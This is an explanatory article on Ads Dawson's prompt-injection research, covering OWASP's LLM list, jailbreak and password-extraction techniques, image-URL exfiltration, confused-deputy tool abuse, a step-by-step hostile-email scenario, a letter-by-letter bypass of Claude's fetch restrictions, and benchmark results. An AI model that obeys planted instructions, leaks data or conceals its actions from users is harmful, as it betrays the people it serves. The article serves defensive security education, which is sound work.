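# Ads Dawson on prompt injection: risks and defenses in applications built on language models

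## Ads Dawson's work and what Dawson means by prompt injection

Ads Dawson is a security engineer who works on applications built around large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to text. Much of Dawson's public work concerns prompt injection, which is text that makes a model act against the application's instructions. For example, a company might set up a support chatbot to discuss only its own products, and a customer might type something that makes the chatbot print its confidential instructions. Dawson is a Staff AI Security Researcher at the AI security company Dreadnode, according to Antisyphon Training's *Exfil Everything*, the announcement of an August 2026 keynote about stealing data from AI agents. Dawson's work is largely red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Dawson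 is also lead author of AIRTBench, a benchmark of how well language models do red teaming themselves.

Dawson started in computer networks through an apprenticeship, with no background in computer science. According to a Bugcrowd profile, Dawson then moved into network penetration testing, application security and then AI. Dawson already knew how to build networks and thought, "why not learn how to break them?" Stackforce's *Ads Dawson*, a copy of a career profile, dates the move into AI to March 2023, when Dawson joined Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, and the move to Dreadnode to October 2024. Alongside these jobs, Dawson takes part in bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws. Dawson has used Bugcrowd, which runs such programs, both as a customer and as a hunter. Antisyphon Training lists Dawson as second in Canada for 2026 on another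 platform, HackerOne.

### The OWASP list and whose words it carries

Introductions of Dawson usually mention the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the ten most serious security risks in software that uses language models. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes free security guidance written by volunteers. The introductions differ on Dawson's role. Antisyphon Training's biography says Dawson "founded" the OWASP GenAI Security Project, the larger body that now maintains the list. *Guarding LLM and NLP APIs* (2023), MLOps Community's page for a talk by Dawson, says "co-founded". Lakera, a security company that worked with Cohere, called Dawson a "founding core contributor", and ISC2's speaker biography, *Ads Dawson*, gives the title "Technical Lead".

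In WE'RE IN!'s *Ads Dawson on developing the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Models*, a podcast interview from June 2024, Dawson credited the project manager, "Steve", with starting the project, saying he "had already set that up to be completely honest". Dawson had just started the Cohere job, saw what was probably a LinkedIn post about the new project, and joined to learn.

Steve is Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at Contrast Security. Wilson wrote version 0.1 alone over a weekend in spring 2023, and OWASP approved the project that May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means*. Wilson says in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* that ChatGPT produced the first draft from research summaries and a few entries in OWASP's older list for web applications. When OWASP (2026) announced the latest edition, it called Wilson the founder of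 the LLM list and Scott Clinton a co-founder of the wider project.

OWASP's credits for Dawson are more modest and more believable than the speaker biography. They show that "founding member" is a fair description of Dawson but "founder" is wrong. For version 1.0, OWASP listed Wilson as "Overall Lead" and Dawson as one of thirteen "Experts". For version 1.1, released in October 2023, OWASP (2023) named Dawson "v1.1 Release Lead & Vulnerability Entries Lead".

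Dawson's job as release lead was substantial, but closer to editing than to authorship. OWASP wrote in a project newsletter that Dawson kept the volunteers to a schedule. According to the newsletter, the first round of work fixed typos and inconsistencies, the second took in community amendments, and the leads for the individual entries then wrote the changes. The project thanked Dawson in OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) for leading an effort that dealt with 35 suggestions and added the list's first diagram of where the risks fall in a typical application.

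A group of nearly 500 people, more than 125 of them active contributors, produced the list. Contributors wrote up 43 possible threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Sub-teams then revised each entry and put it out for public review. Dawson was responsible for the entries on training data poisoning, sensitive information disclosure and model theft, but not the one on prompt injection, which tops the list. Dawson followed that entry's discussion at a distance, telling the WE'RE IN! interviewer that it had produced "incredible conversations" and so many debates that "I had to mute the Slack channel". As entries lead, Dawson presumably saw every entry before release, and the Cohere article discussed below reuses the one on prompt injection. This suggests that Dawson was willing to endorse the entry, though its arguments are not necessarily Dawson's own.

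### The record of Dawson's own views

There is little on record from Dawson outside OWASP. The fullest statement is Cohere's *The state of AI security* (2023), a long article that Dawson wrote for the company's blog. The article uses "we" to mean Cohere, so some of its advice may reflect company policy as much as Dawson's own views. There is also a slide deck from the same year. The 2024 interview is the best source for how Dawson talks about the subject when not speaking for an employer, although the transcript is rough and in places gets even OWASP's name wrong. The 2025 AIRTBench paper, which has several authors, examines what models can do as attackers.

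Dawson's later appearances add less. The announcement of a 2025 podcast, Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks' *Continuous Red Teaming in the AI Era*, lists topics in the hosts' words, and the blurb for the 2026 keynote is promotional copy that Dawson may not have written. *Straight talk on AI security with Exabeam’s Steve Wilson* (Dawson and Sandoval, 2024) presents Wilson's views.

Only the published transcript of the 2024 interview is safe to quote. Synack's page for the interview, *Ads Dawson on developing the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Models*, has two "notable quotes" under Dawson's name and three paragraphs in the first person, but none of this wording appears in the transcript. Parts of it match what Dawson said, particularly on threat modeling (mapping a system's parts and data flows to find what an attacker could reach), so it may be a paraphrase.

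### How outside text gets into the prompt

An LLM application usually sends the model more than what the user typed. The developer writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions on what the model should do and avoid, and the application places the user's message after it. Many applications also search the web or a company's files and add whatever looks relevant, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives all of this as a single input and bases its answer on the whole.

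Simon Willison, a programmer who helped create the Django web framework, coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. In RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry’s Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, an interview from late 2023, he illustrated it with a translation tool. The developer writes an instruction to translate the following text from English into French, and the program appends the user's text. If that text is a request to forget the translation and tell a poem about a pirate, the model writes the poem. This is harmless, but the same thing can happen in a program with access to somebody's email.

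MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalog of software weaknesses, attributes prompt injection to the model's design. LLMs treat all instructions as legitimate, so they often cannot identify malicious ones. Any outside content that enters the prompt could therefore carry an attack, including a page that the application fetched by itself.

Dawson's 2023 definitions distinguish attacks by how the text reaches the model. In a direct prompt injection, a malicious user "overwrites or reveals the underlying system prompt", and may then gain access to functions and data stores that the model can reach. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in outside content for the model to read, such as a website or a file. The attacker can then use the conversation against the user or other systems connected to the model. The text can be invisible to people as long as the model can parse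 it. In one of OWASP's examples, a résumé contains an instruction to call the candidate excellent, and a recruiter who asks for a summary is told that the candidate is excellent. This attack deceives the application's user, who in a direct injection would be the attacker.

Almost every word of these definitions comes from OWASP's *LLM01*, the web version of the prompt injection entry. Dawson made one important cut in the Cohere article, removing OWASP's description of direct injections as "also known as 'jailbreaking'", and has not explained why.

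The article also carries over a weak sentence that describes indirect injection as making the model's "output steering" less stable, which explains very little. In the PDF of version 1.1, OWASP used a better term at the same spot, "confused deputy", meaning a program with legitimate authority that an attacker tricks into using that authority on the attacker's behalf. This trick makes a poisoned web page dangerous because the model has permissions that the page's author lacks. Dawson does use the term later in the article, when discussing how one plugin might set off another.

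### Five kinds of attack

Dawson then gives five examples of prompt injection and notes that there are others. Jailbreaking gets the model to drop its ethical limits and produce toxic or otherwise forbidden output. The standard example is the "DAN" (Do Anything Now) prompt. In virtualization, the attacker sets a request that would usually fail inside a fiction, such as a video game. In side-stepping, the attacker avoids the forbidden question and asks indirect ones, such as for a hint about a password or for the letters it does not contain.

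A multi-prompt attack splits a request for secret information across several messages. The attacker asks for the first letter of a password, then the second, so that no single message requests the whole password. A multi-language attack makes the request in a language other than English, on the theory that a model trained mostly on English text handles other languages less well. Dawson's example is a request, written in Spanish, for a password.

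The list is a loose classification. Jailbreaking is an attacker's goal, while the other four are ways of asking that could be used to obtain either forbidden content or a company secret. In all five examples, someone types directly to the chatbot. None involves malicious instructions planted in a document, although the injection breach Dawson works through later in the same article is indirect. The list is a useful sample of what a tester would try by hand, but a developer who treated it as complete would miss indirect injection.

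### The comparison with SQL injection

Dawson explains prompt injection to readers who know web security by comparing it to SQL injection. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website takes the name from a login form and pastes it into a query. An attacker types a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then a command, which the database runs. The developer made the same mistake as in Willison's translation tool, where the program also joined untrusted text to trusted instructions.

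Dawson is interested in how prompt injection differs from SQL injection. SQL injection uses structured queries, while prompt injection uses flexible, unstructured ones, often just raw text. In the 2024 interview, Dawson called the input "free flowing text", with "so many different ways of circumventing" the controls. The closest equivalent Dawson could offer was fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to see which ones break it.

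SQL has a fixed grammar, so a defender can at least describe what a suspicious input looks like. Prompt injection is harder to filter because an attacker can ask for a password through a riddle, a game, a series of innocent questions or a sentence in Spanish, and a filter that catches one of these forms may miss another.

But the variety of possible attacks is probably the smaller part of the difference. Developers have a dependable fix for SQL injection, the parameterized query, and don't have to rely on listing bad inputs. The program sends the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. According to OWASP's entry, LLMs lack an equivalent because they "do not segregate instructions and external data from each other". Willison, who drew the same contrast from experience, could tell a developer which line to change to fix an ordinary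 web flaw but had no such advice for prompt injection. Dawson's comparison is sound as far as it goes, but it could leave a reader thinking that a large enough filter would prevent prompt injection.

### Whether a jailbreak is a prompt injection

Willison would not count the first item on Dawson's list as prompt injection. He sees a jailbreak as an attack on a model's safety training, in which a user gets the model to say something it should refuse to say. Prompt injection is an attack on an application built with the model. His main example is an email assistant that receives a stranger's message telling it to find password reset links, forward them and delete the evidence. The mailbox's owner loses the account without having done anything unusual.

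Jailbreaking and prompt injection differ in how much harm they do and in what counts as an adequate defense. Willison thought a successful jailbreak did limited damage, perhaps producing an embarrassing screenshot or a recipe the user could have found elsewhere. An attacker who injects instructions into a system with private data can steal that data. Developers train models to resist jailbreaks and can tolerate occasional failures. A security control against prompt injection is inadequate even if it works 99% of the time, because attackers keep trying until they find the remaining 1% and then share it. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also separates the two, but acknowledges that people often use the terms synonymously. Willison's low estimate of jailbreak harm assumes that a model knows nothing more dangerous than a search engine would find. The estimate has therefore aged less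 well than the rest of the argument, but the point about defenses does not depend on it.

Dawson's usage falls somewhere between Willison's and OWASP's. In 2023 OWASP treated jailbreaking and direct injection as the same thing, while Dawson treats jailbreaking as one of several examples of prompt injection. In the 2024 interview, Dawson defined the term even more broadly, as using "unstructured natural language as inputs to a model" to get it to perform some function. Taken literally, that covers nearly every prompt. The interviewer had asked whether the attempt to buy a Chevrolet from a chatbot for a dollar counted, and Dawson did not say.

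The broad usage is convenient for a red teamer. The same role-play that gets a model to produce banned content may also get it to recite its system prompt, and someone testing an application will try every available trick without classifying it. But the broad usage can mislead the people who have to fix the problems. Dawson's article introduces prompt injection as a worry for Cohere's customers "especially in light of growing public awareness about LLM jailbreaks", and a customer who takes prompt injection to mean jailbreaking may buy a filter for offensive language and leave the assistant free to send email. Dawson's own examples suggest that Willison has the stronger argument. Most of them are attempts to get a password, and leaking a password is a security breach even if the model's output contains nothing offensive.

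## How injected text becomes a breach through model output and tools

A language model only produces text. If the attacker is chatting with the model directly, that text may itself be the breach, as with the password requests among Dawson's five examples. Otherwise, an injected instruction usually does no harm until something outside the model acts on its output. A browser might run a script in the reply, or a mail program might send a message in response to a command in the reply.

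Dawson's 2023 material has cases of both. The script runs because of insecure output handling, which means passing a model's output to a browser, database or other program without checking it. (OWASP now calls this "improper output handling".) Sending the message usually involves excessive agency, which means the developer has given the model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs.

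### Output that other software trusts

In the Cohere article, Dawson wrote that prompt injection can trigger weaknesses elsewhere in an application, such as cross-site scripting (XSS). In XSS, an attacker gets a script into a web page that other people view, perhaps by typing it into a comment box. If the site does not check the comment, every visitor's browser runs the script as if it were the site's own. The script can then copy the session token that keeps the visitor logged in, or rewrite the page.

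An attacker can also use a chatbot to run a script in a user's browser. An indirect injection can get the model to include the script in its answer. The browser then runs the script if the application puts the answer into its page without escaping it (converting the characters that mark code into harmless ones). Dawson's article skips this step, going from prompt injection to a textbook account of cross-site scripting (XSS) through a comment box. Readers have to work out that the model's answer takes the place of the comment.

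Security researcher Johann Rehberger had already explained this step that spring in *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He pointed out that the danger depends on where the model's answer ends up. It can cause XSS in a web page or SQL injection in a database query, and some applications run operating system commands based on it. He thought developers were less likely to have considered link previews. Many chat programs automatically fetch any link that appears in a conversation. An injected instruction can get the model to summarize the conversation and append the summary to a link to the attacker's server, which then receives it without anyone clicking. Rehberger listed six chat programs that fetched links this way, including Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams.

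Dawson used Rehberger's research in a June 2023 talk with Jared Krause, a software developer at Cohere. Their slides, *Securing LLM and NLP APIs* (Dawson and Krause, 2023), list three items under prompt injection: one plugin setting off another, invented software packages, and data theft through XSS. For data theft, they credit Rehberger's pages on an attack against Bing Chat. The slides list jailbreaks separately, as "prompt hacking", but Dawson dropped this division in the Cohere article six months later.

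XSS is a loose label for this kind of theft, which often needs no script. In the common version that Willison (2026) describes, the attacker gets the chatbot to display an image whose web address contains the stolen data. When the browser requests the image, it sends that data to the attacker's server. A developer who took the XSS label literally might strip scripts from the model's answers but still allow images.

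The invented packages also fit poorly here, because they involve no injection. A model sometimes recommends a code library that does not exist, and an attacker who notices can publish malicious code under that name. A developer who installs it has trusted the model's output too much.

The general rule to draw from these cases is that applications should treat a model's output as untrusted. The rule is implicit in Dawson's article and slides, but Dawson does not state it. In the article, Dawson calls APIs "inherently untrustworthy" and says that applications must treat plugins as potentially untrustworthy. Rehberger states the rule explicitly, writing that data coming back from a model "is considered untrusted".

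Image leaks were still appearing in commercial products three years later. In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security reported one in Salesforce's Agentforce. A stranger could put hidden instructions in a public sales inquiry form, and when an employee asked the AI about the inquiry, it added an image whose URL contained other customers' email addresses. In January 2026, the mail program Superhuman had a similar flaw. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one hostile message caused the AI to send the attacker the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial or medical.

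Both companies had anticipated this and restricted the sites from which the browser could load images. Salesforce's list of approved sites included an expired domain, which the researchers registered. Superhuman's included a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can set up a form that stores whatever data arrives in a web request. So a single bad entry on the list can leave a product vulnerable even when its developers know about the weakness.

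### Tools that act with the user's authority

In the Cohere article, Dawson warns that letting a model use elevated privileges and basic operations on sensitive data, "such as CRUD operations" (create, read, update and delete), adds to whatever risk the API already carries. An assistant that can only read customer records can leak them, while one with all four permissions can also change a payment address or delete the file.

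A model calls a tool by writing a short structured request that names a function and the values to give it. Ordinary code in the application then runs the function, often under the account of the person using the assistant. The mail server or database confirms that the account has permission, but it can't check whether the user or a web page the model has just read prompted the action, which makes the assistant a confused deputy.

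Dawson and Krause titled their GitHub example "The Confused Deputy". The example, also from Rehberger, concerned a ChatGPT plugin for working with code. Programmers store code on GitHub, much of it private. Someone who writes a hostile web page can't access a stranger's private code, but a plugin that the stranger has connected to GitHub may be able to.

The slides classify this as cross-plugin request forgery (CPRF), in which content that the model reads through one plugin causes it to call another without the user's intent. The name comes from cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. In the Cohere article, Dawson explains CPRF as tricking "a user's browser" into acting on a trusted website, but that describes the older attack. In CPRF, the application makes the request, and the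 browser may play no part. Websites commonly stop the older attack by putting a secret value in their forms that a hostile page cannot read, but this does not stop a request from an application that has valid credentials.

The article's main case combines XSS with CPRF. A consumer application has several plugins, and its model, acting as a confused deputy, activates one the user did not ask for. The attacker can then transfer funds or change the account's email address. If the victim is an administrator, the attacker may control the whole application. Dawson presents this as one of three "real-world examples" under the heading "Fraudulent scam by unknown remote attacker", but gives no victim, product or date, so it is better read as a plausible scenario. The GitHub and Bing Chat examples are stronger evidence because Rehberger had published the details, although they were a researcher's demonstrations,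 not crimes.

OWASP traces excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Willison's notes include an example from November 2025, when the security company PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's AI programming tool, through a web page with instructions in tiny print. By default Antigravity would not open certain private files, but its developers had also given the model a tool that could run any command on the computer. The model used that tool to print a file containing passwords for a cloud account.

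Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had too much autonomy. A flaw reported in May 2026 let it send email to the user's own inbox without approval, which Microsoft may have thought harmless because only the user received the mail. These messages could contain images from outside sites, and opening such a message sent data to the attacker, including links that gave access to the user's stored files without a login. The attack needed both a tool that the model could use unsupervised and a mail program that displayed outside images in the model's messages.

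### An illustration: one hostile email

This example is invented, but each step resembles something in the cases above. A company gives its sales staff an assistant that can read the inbox, look up customer records and send mail. All three functions run under the employee's account.

1. An attacker emails an employee. The message looks like a routine question about an order, but it also contains text meant for the assistant, asking for customers' contact details. The mail server delivers it, as it would any other message.
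2. The employee asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail. The application fetches the new messages and adds their text to the prompt, alongside the system prompt and the employee's request. The attacker's words have now crossed a trust boundary, a point where data passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. Nothing has leaked yet.
3. The model writes a request to search the customer records, and the application runs it. The database confirms that the employee's account has access and returns the records. Its log shows a normal search by a member of the sales staff.
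4. The application adds the records to the prompt so that the model can continue. The prompt now contains both private data and the attacker's instructions for what to do with it.
5. The model writes a request to email the records to the attacker. The mail server accepts it, because the employee has permission to send mail.
6. The employee reads a summary of the morning's mail, which mentions a question about an order.

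Removing the send function might not protect the records. The model could put them in the address of an image in the summary, and the employee's browser would send them to the server at that address when it loaded the image. Superhuman's users were exposed to a nearly identical attack. Blocking outside images would not be enough either if the assistant could still send mail. A defender has to find every way data can leave the system, including those that people don't usually think of as sending data.

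Write permissions increase the risk. If the assistant could also update records, the email could include an instruction to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. A check on outgoing messages would not catch this, because no data would have to leave the company.

The weakness in this example comes from giving an assistant that reads strangers' mail the authority to search private records and send them out. The ordinary software has no bug in the usual sense. The mail server delivered mail, and the database returned results to an authorized account, so a tester who examined each part separately could pass them all. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* opens its attack scenarios with a similar personal assistant.

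### The comparison with browsers in 2005

Dawson was still using web security to explain these attacks in August 2026, in the keynote with Mike Takahashi, a red teamer at the AI security company Zenity. According to Antisyphon Training's announcement, an AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools to carry out a task in several steps, "has the same trust boundary problem your browser had in 2005". The talk was to cover a year of data theft bugs in AI products already in use, and to show how the mechanism behind XSS now lets attackers steal personal information, business data and private messages. The announcement does not name the products or explain how the attacks worked.

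The comparison holds for the basic mistake. A web page may mix the site's own code with text from strangers, and if the site has not separated them, the browser runs all of it with the site's authority. An agent's prompt also mixes trusted and untrusted text, and the agent may act on all of it with the user's authority.

But the comparison probably makes agents sound safer than they are. Even in 2005, browsers kept sites separate, so a script on a discussion forum could not normally read a visitor's bank page in another window. An agent with access to mail, files and customer records has no such separation between them unless the developer builds it, which is why the hostile email in the example above reached the customer records.

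The announcement also promised ways around "every common mitigation". The phrase is promotional, but a case from the month before the talk shows what it might mean. Anthropic had restricted the tool that its Claude assistant uses to fetch web pages. Claude could visit only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched, so it could not make up an address containing stolen data.

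Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had found a way around the rule. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and more links behind each of those. He included instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by following the links one letter at a time. Every address was on a page that Claude had already fetched, so the rule allowed each visit, but together the visits spelled out the user's name. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem itself, stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched.

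### What OWASP's 2026 data say about the emphasis

Dawson's 2023 material gives more space to XSS than to excessive permissions. OWASP's 2026 list offers a rough test of that emphasis, since it was the first edition to use data on actual incidents. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, then built software to sort them by risk. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail. The incident data counted for a quarter of each risk's ranking, and a vote among practitioners for the rest. OWASP's announcement mentions only "thousands" of incidents. The exact figures come from two security companies: ReversingLabs, which interviewed Steve Wilson, and Invicti, which quotes the OWASP list at length in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

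Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the count cannot confirm it, because it would also be low if attackers rarely tried prompt injection. Invicti goes too far when it tells readers that low counts "mean the defenses are working".

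The way people record incidents may explain part of the gap. Prompt injection is how an attack starts, but a database may record the attack by its result. Superhuman's leak could reasonably count as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information or improper output handling. If OWASP's software put each incident under a single heading, it may have classified many injections by their consequences. Records in a vulnerability database are also mostly reports of flaws that attackers may never have used. The data are therefore a weak guide to how much harm prompt injection does, and could overstate or understate it.

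The evidence on excessive agency is more consistent, since both the vote and the incidents supported its rise from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, said in OWASP's announcement that expert judgment and the record "agree most clearly" on this risk. Zenity sells security for agents, so Bargury has an interest in the result, but Invicti reads the data the same way. Excessive agency probably rose because the applications changed. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most early LLM applications were chat windows or tools that performed one step, but by 2026 agents with memory, file access and permission to act had become the norm.

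Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He argues that an AI system can repair its own security flaws only if it has enough freedom to act, so restricting it makes it less secure. This may be true of an agent that maintains software, but it is hard to see how it applies to the mail assistant, which would not become safer by gaining access to more customer records.

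Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop on the list. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it fell "because everything above it got more urgent", not because developers had solved the problem. OWASP also expanded the entry to cover programs that automatically fetch images and links in a model's output. Rehberger described this weakness in 2023, and it leaked data from Superhuman and Salesforce.

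Dawson was right to present output as a danger, and the examples from the 2023 slides are still relevant. But more of the risk now comes from what the model has permission to do. The warning about elevated privileges, a single sentence near the start of the Cohere article, therefore looks more important than the XSS attack that Dawson works through in detail.

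## Why Dawson does not rely on fixing the model

Dawson supports the obvious remedy for prompt injection, which is to train models not to follow injected instructions, but treats it as one measure among several. An assistant's permissions would matter much less if that training fully succeeded. Dawson has never set out the reasons for not relying on it in one place, so this section draws the argument from scattered remarks, some of them about other attacks.

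### How far Dawson's own words go

Dawson is most explicit about the variety of possible attacks, which is the reason for the comparison with fuzzing in the 2024 WE'RE IN! interview. Fuzzing can reveal a flaw, but a program that survives a million odd inputs may still fail on the next one. The comparison implies, though Dawson did not say so, that a model may resist every prompt in a test and still fail on one the testers never tried.

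The interviewer asked Dawson about security staff whose model refuses to help them hack, even for a good purpose. Dawson replied that getting a model to produce malware was possible "regardless of what the guardrails are right now", adding, "You just have to ask the right thing." Guardrails are the limits that a developer trains or builds into a model. Dawson immediately mentioned "a lot of caveats", including the model's tendency to make things up. The remark is about jailbreaks, where a person chatting with a model can rephrase a request after each refusal. It probably applies to prompt injection too, but less strongly, because someone who plants text in a web page often can't see how the model responded.

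The 2023 Cohere article is more measured. In discussing attackers who extract a model's training data, it calls for "not only initial model safety measures" but also continuing research and red teaming throughout a model's life. It also recommends protections for LLM applications in general at several levels, from the model down to the network.

Dawson never calls model training useless. In their 2023 slides, Dawson and Krause recommended regularly testing Cohere's models against prompt injection and benchmarking the results, which would make little sense if the models could not improve. The record supports the inference that Dawson would not trust a model as the only defense against injection, but nothing stronger.

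### A theorem about bad behavior

The last of those slides lists security frameworks and one academic paper, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), which is marked "PROPOSED". In it, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues set out to prove that if training makes a bad behavior rare without removing it, some prompt can bring it back. This is the closest thing in Dawson's material to a theoretical case against relying on the model. But the paper was then two months old, and the slide gives only its title and the name of its method, so Dawson and Krause may have meant only that it was worth reading.

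The method, Behavior Expectation Bounds, starts with a single behavior, such as politeness, and a function B that scores any sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The model's behavior after a prompt is the average score of the sentences it might produce next. Training is meant to push this average toward +1.

The method then treats the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of two parts:

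P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved part and P₊ the well-behaved part. The weight α is the share of P₋ before any prompt, and in a well-trained model it may be tiny. The theorem needs two more assumptions. First, the two parts must stay distinguishable. When P₋ produces a sentence, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must average more than some positive number β. Second, P₋ must behave badly after every prompt, with an average score no higher than a negative number γ.

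Under these assumptions, for any margin ε above zero, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences the prompt needs is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

In the proof, a prompt that P₋ is much more likely than P₊ to produce shifts the model's weight toward P₋, and each further sentence of this kind multiplies the odds of P₋ by roughly e^β. If β is 5, the low end of the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 150. If α is one in a million and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If training makes the bad behavior a thousand times rarer, the formula gives 4.9, so the attacker needs only one more sentence.

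The paper also covers instructions placed before the attacker's text, such as a system prompt. These help, but the attack needs to grow only in proportion to their length. In a test on Llama 2 13B Chat, a default prompt of this kind delayed the failure by about one sentence. For these tests, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of the model to behave badly, then fed its text to the original, which began to behave badly after about three sentences.

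This doesn't show that an attack on a given product is practical. The theorem doesn't apply if training removes a behavior entirely, and nobody can extract the two parts from a real model to check whether they meet the assumptions. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this and used the retrained copy as a stand-in for P₋. They could make that copy because Meta publishes Llama's weights, but someone attacking a closed commercial model usually can't. Getting the model to produce one bad sentence also isn't enough to complete an action such as a bank transfer, and a product may limit the length of outside text or block suspicious output.

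Another problem with applying the theorem to prompt injection is that the function B scores a sentence without regard to who asked for it. A command to forward a file is good behavior if the user requested it, but a breach if the request came from a stranger's email. The theorem therefore fits jailbreaks, where the output itself is bad, much better than a confused deputy.

### Testing models as attackers

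*AIRTBench*, a later paper by Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025), measured how well models could attack other AI systems without human help. It used 70 capture-the-flag challenges from Dreadnode's training platform. In each one, the attacking model must find a hidden string of text, the "flag", by breaking into a system whose inner workings it cannot access.

Each model received the same description and starter code as a human player. It could write and run Python, see the results and try again for up to 100 steps. The platform checked each flag automatically, so nobody had to judge whether an attack had worked. Dawson and colleagues tested twelve models, most of them ten times on every challenge. They reported the share of challenges each model solved at least once and the share of its runs that succeeded.

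Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 challenges (61%) and succeeding in 47% of its runs. These models are now more than a year out of date, so the scores are a historical baseline. Success rates also varied by type of attack. On the 20 general prompt injection challenges, the six strongest models succeeded in an average of 49% of runs. They succeeded in 11% on model inversion (reconstructing a model's training data from its answers) and 7% on breaking into the surrounding system.

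But the paper's conclusion that models are good at prompt injection needs a qualification. Three challenges asked the attacker to extract a system prompt, which Dawson's 2023 article gives as a typical aim of direct injection. Four of the six strongest models never managed this, and the other two succeeded in only 3% of runs. Three challenges are too few for a firm conclusion, but the tasks Dawson calls prompt injection clearly varied widely in difficulty.

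The results of one hard challenge, which only 6% of human players had solved, support the comparison with fuzzing. Three models solved it, each by a different route, and Claude tried at least 15 approaches before one worked. Blocking the first successful route would still have left a defender exposed to the other two.

The comparison with human speed is much less convincing. Dawson and colleagues report that models were over 5,000 times as efficient as humans on hard challenges, but the human times they use average more than 2,000 hours on some challenges. Those times almost certainly include all the hours between opening a challenge and solving it, even nights and weekends.

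A capture-the-flag test is weak evidence of how often injection succeeds against deployed applications, because its designers choose the weaknesses, usually make sure that someone can find them, and don't have a security team watching for intruders. The test does show that software can do the repeated rewording that a human attacker once had to do by hand. A run with Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheaper models, cost an average of 13 cents.

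### The case for better models

Developers have also improved defenses by training models to rank instructions by their source. The system prompt takes priority over the user's request, and text from a web page or a tool has no authority. This training makes the model much less likely to follow instructions from the wrong source, but it doesn't strictly separate instructions from data as a parameterized query does.

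The best evidence for this approach comes from system cards, which developers publish with new models to report safety tests. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model's agentic safety had improved most against prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios that tested the model as a browser agent. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside injection benchmark.

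Dawson's 2024 remark about asking the right thing now makes attacks on the best models sound too easy. But the 129 scenarios don't prove that Opus 5 is immune in a browser. Even if they were a random sample of what users encounter, a true failure rate of about 2% could still produce no failures. Results also vary with the task. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

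Some of the improvement also comes from outside the model. In Anthropic's browser tests, an automated attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. The same safeguards cut the attacker's success rate against the older Sonnet 4 from 13.8% to 2.0%. The older model with the new safeguards was therefore safer than the newer model without them, which is close to what one would expect from Dawson's approach.

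Progress has been uneven across the industry, and more capable models are not necessarily safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, 19.6% of attack runs succeeded on average. That average includes models as old as Claude 3 Haiku, so it is a poor guide to the best current ones. Among OpenAI's models, attackers succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4, but in only 8.4% against the small GPT-5 Nano.

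### What human attackers found

Fixed tests tend to make a model look safer than it is because nobody adapts the attacks to it. Public competitions address this by paying people to find new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early such contest, which covered harmful content as well as prompt injection. In one of the paper's examples, a user persuades a medical AI assistant to disclose another patient's records.

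A second contest, in late 2025, tested only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. An attacker controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

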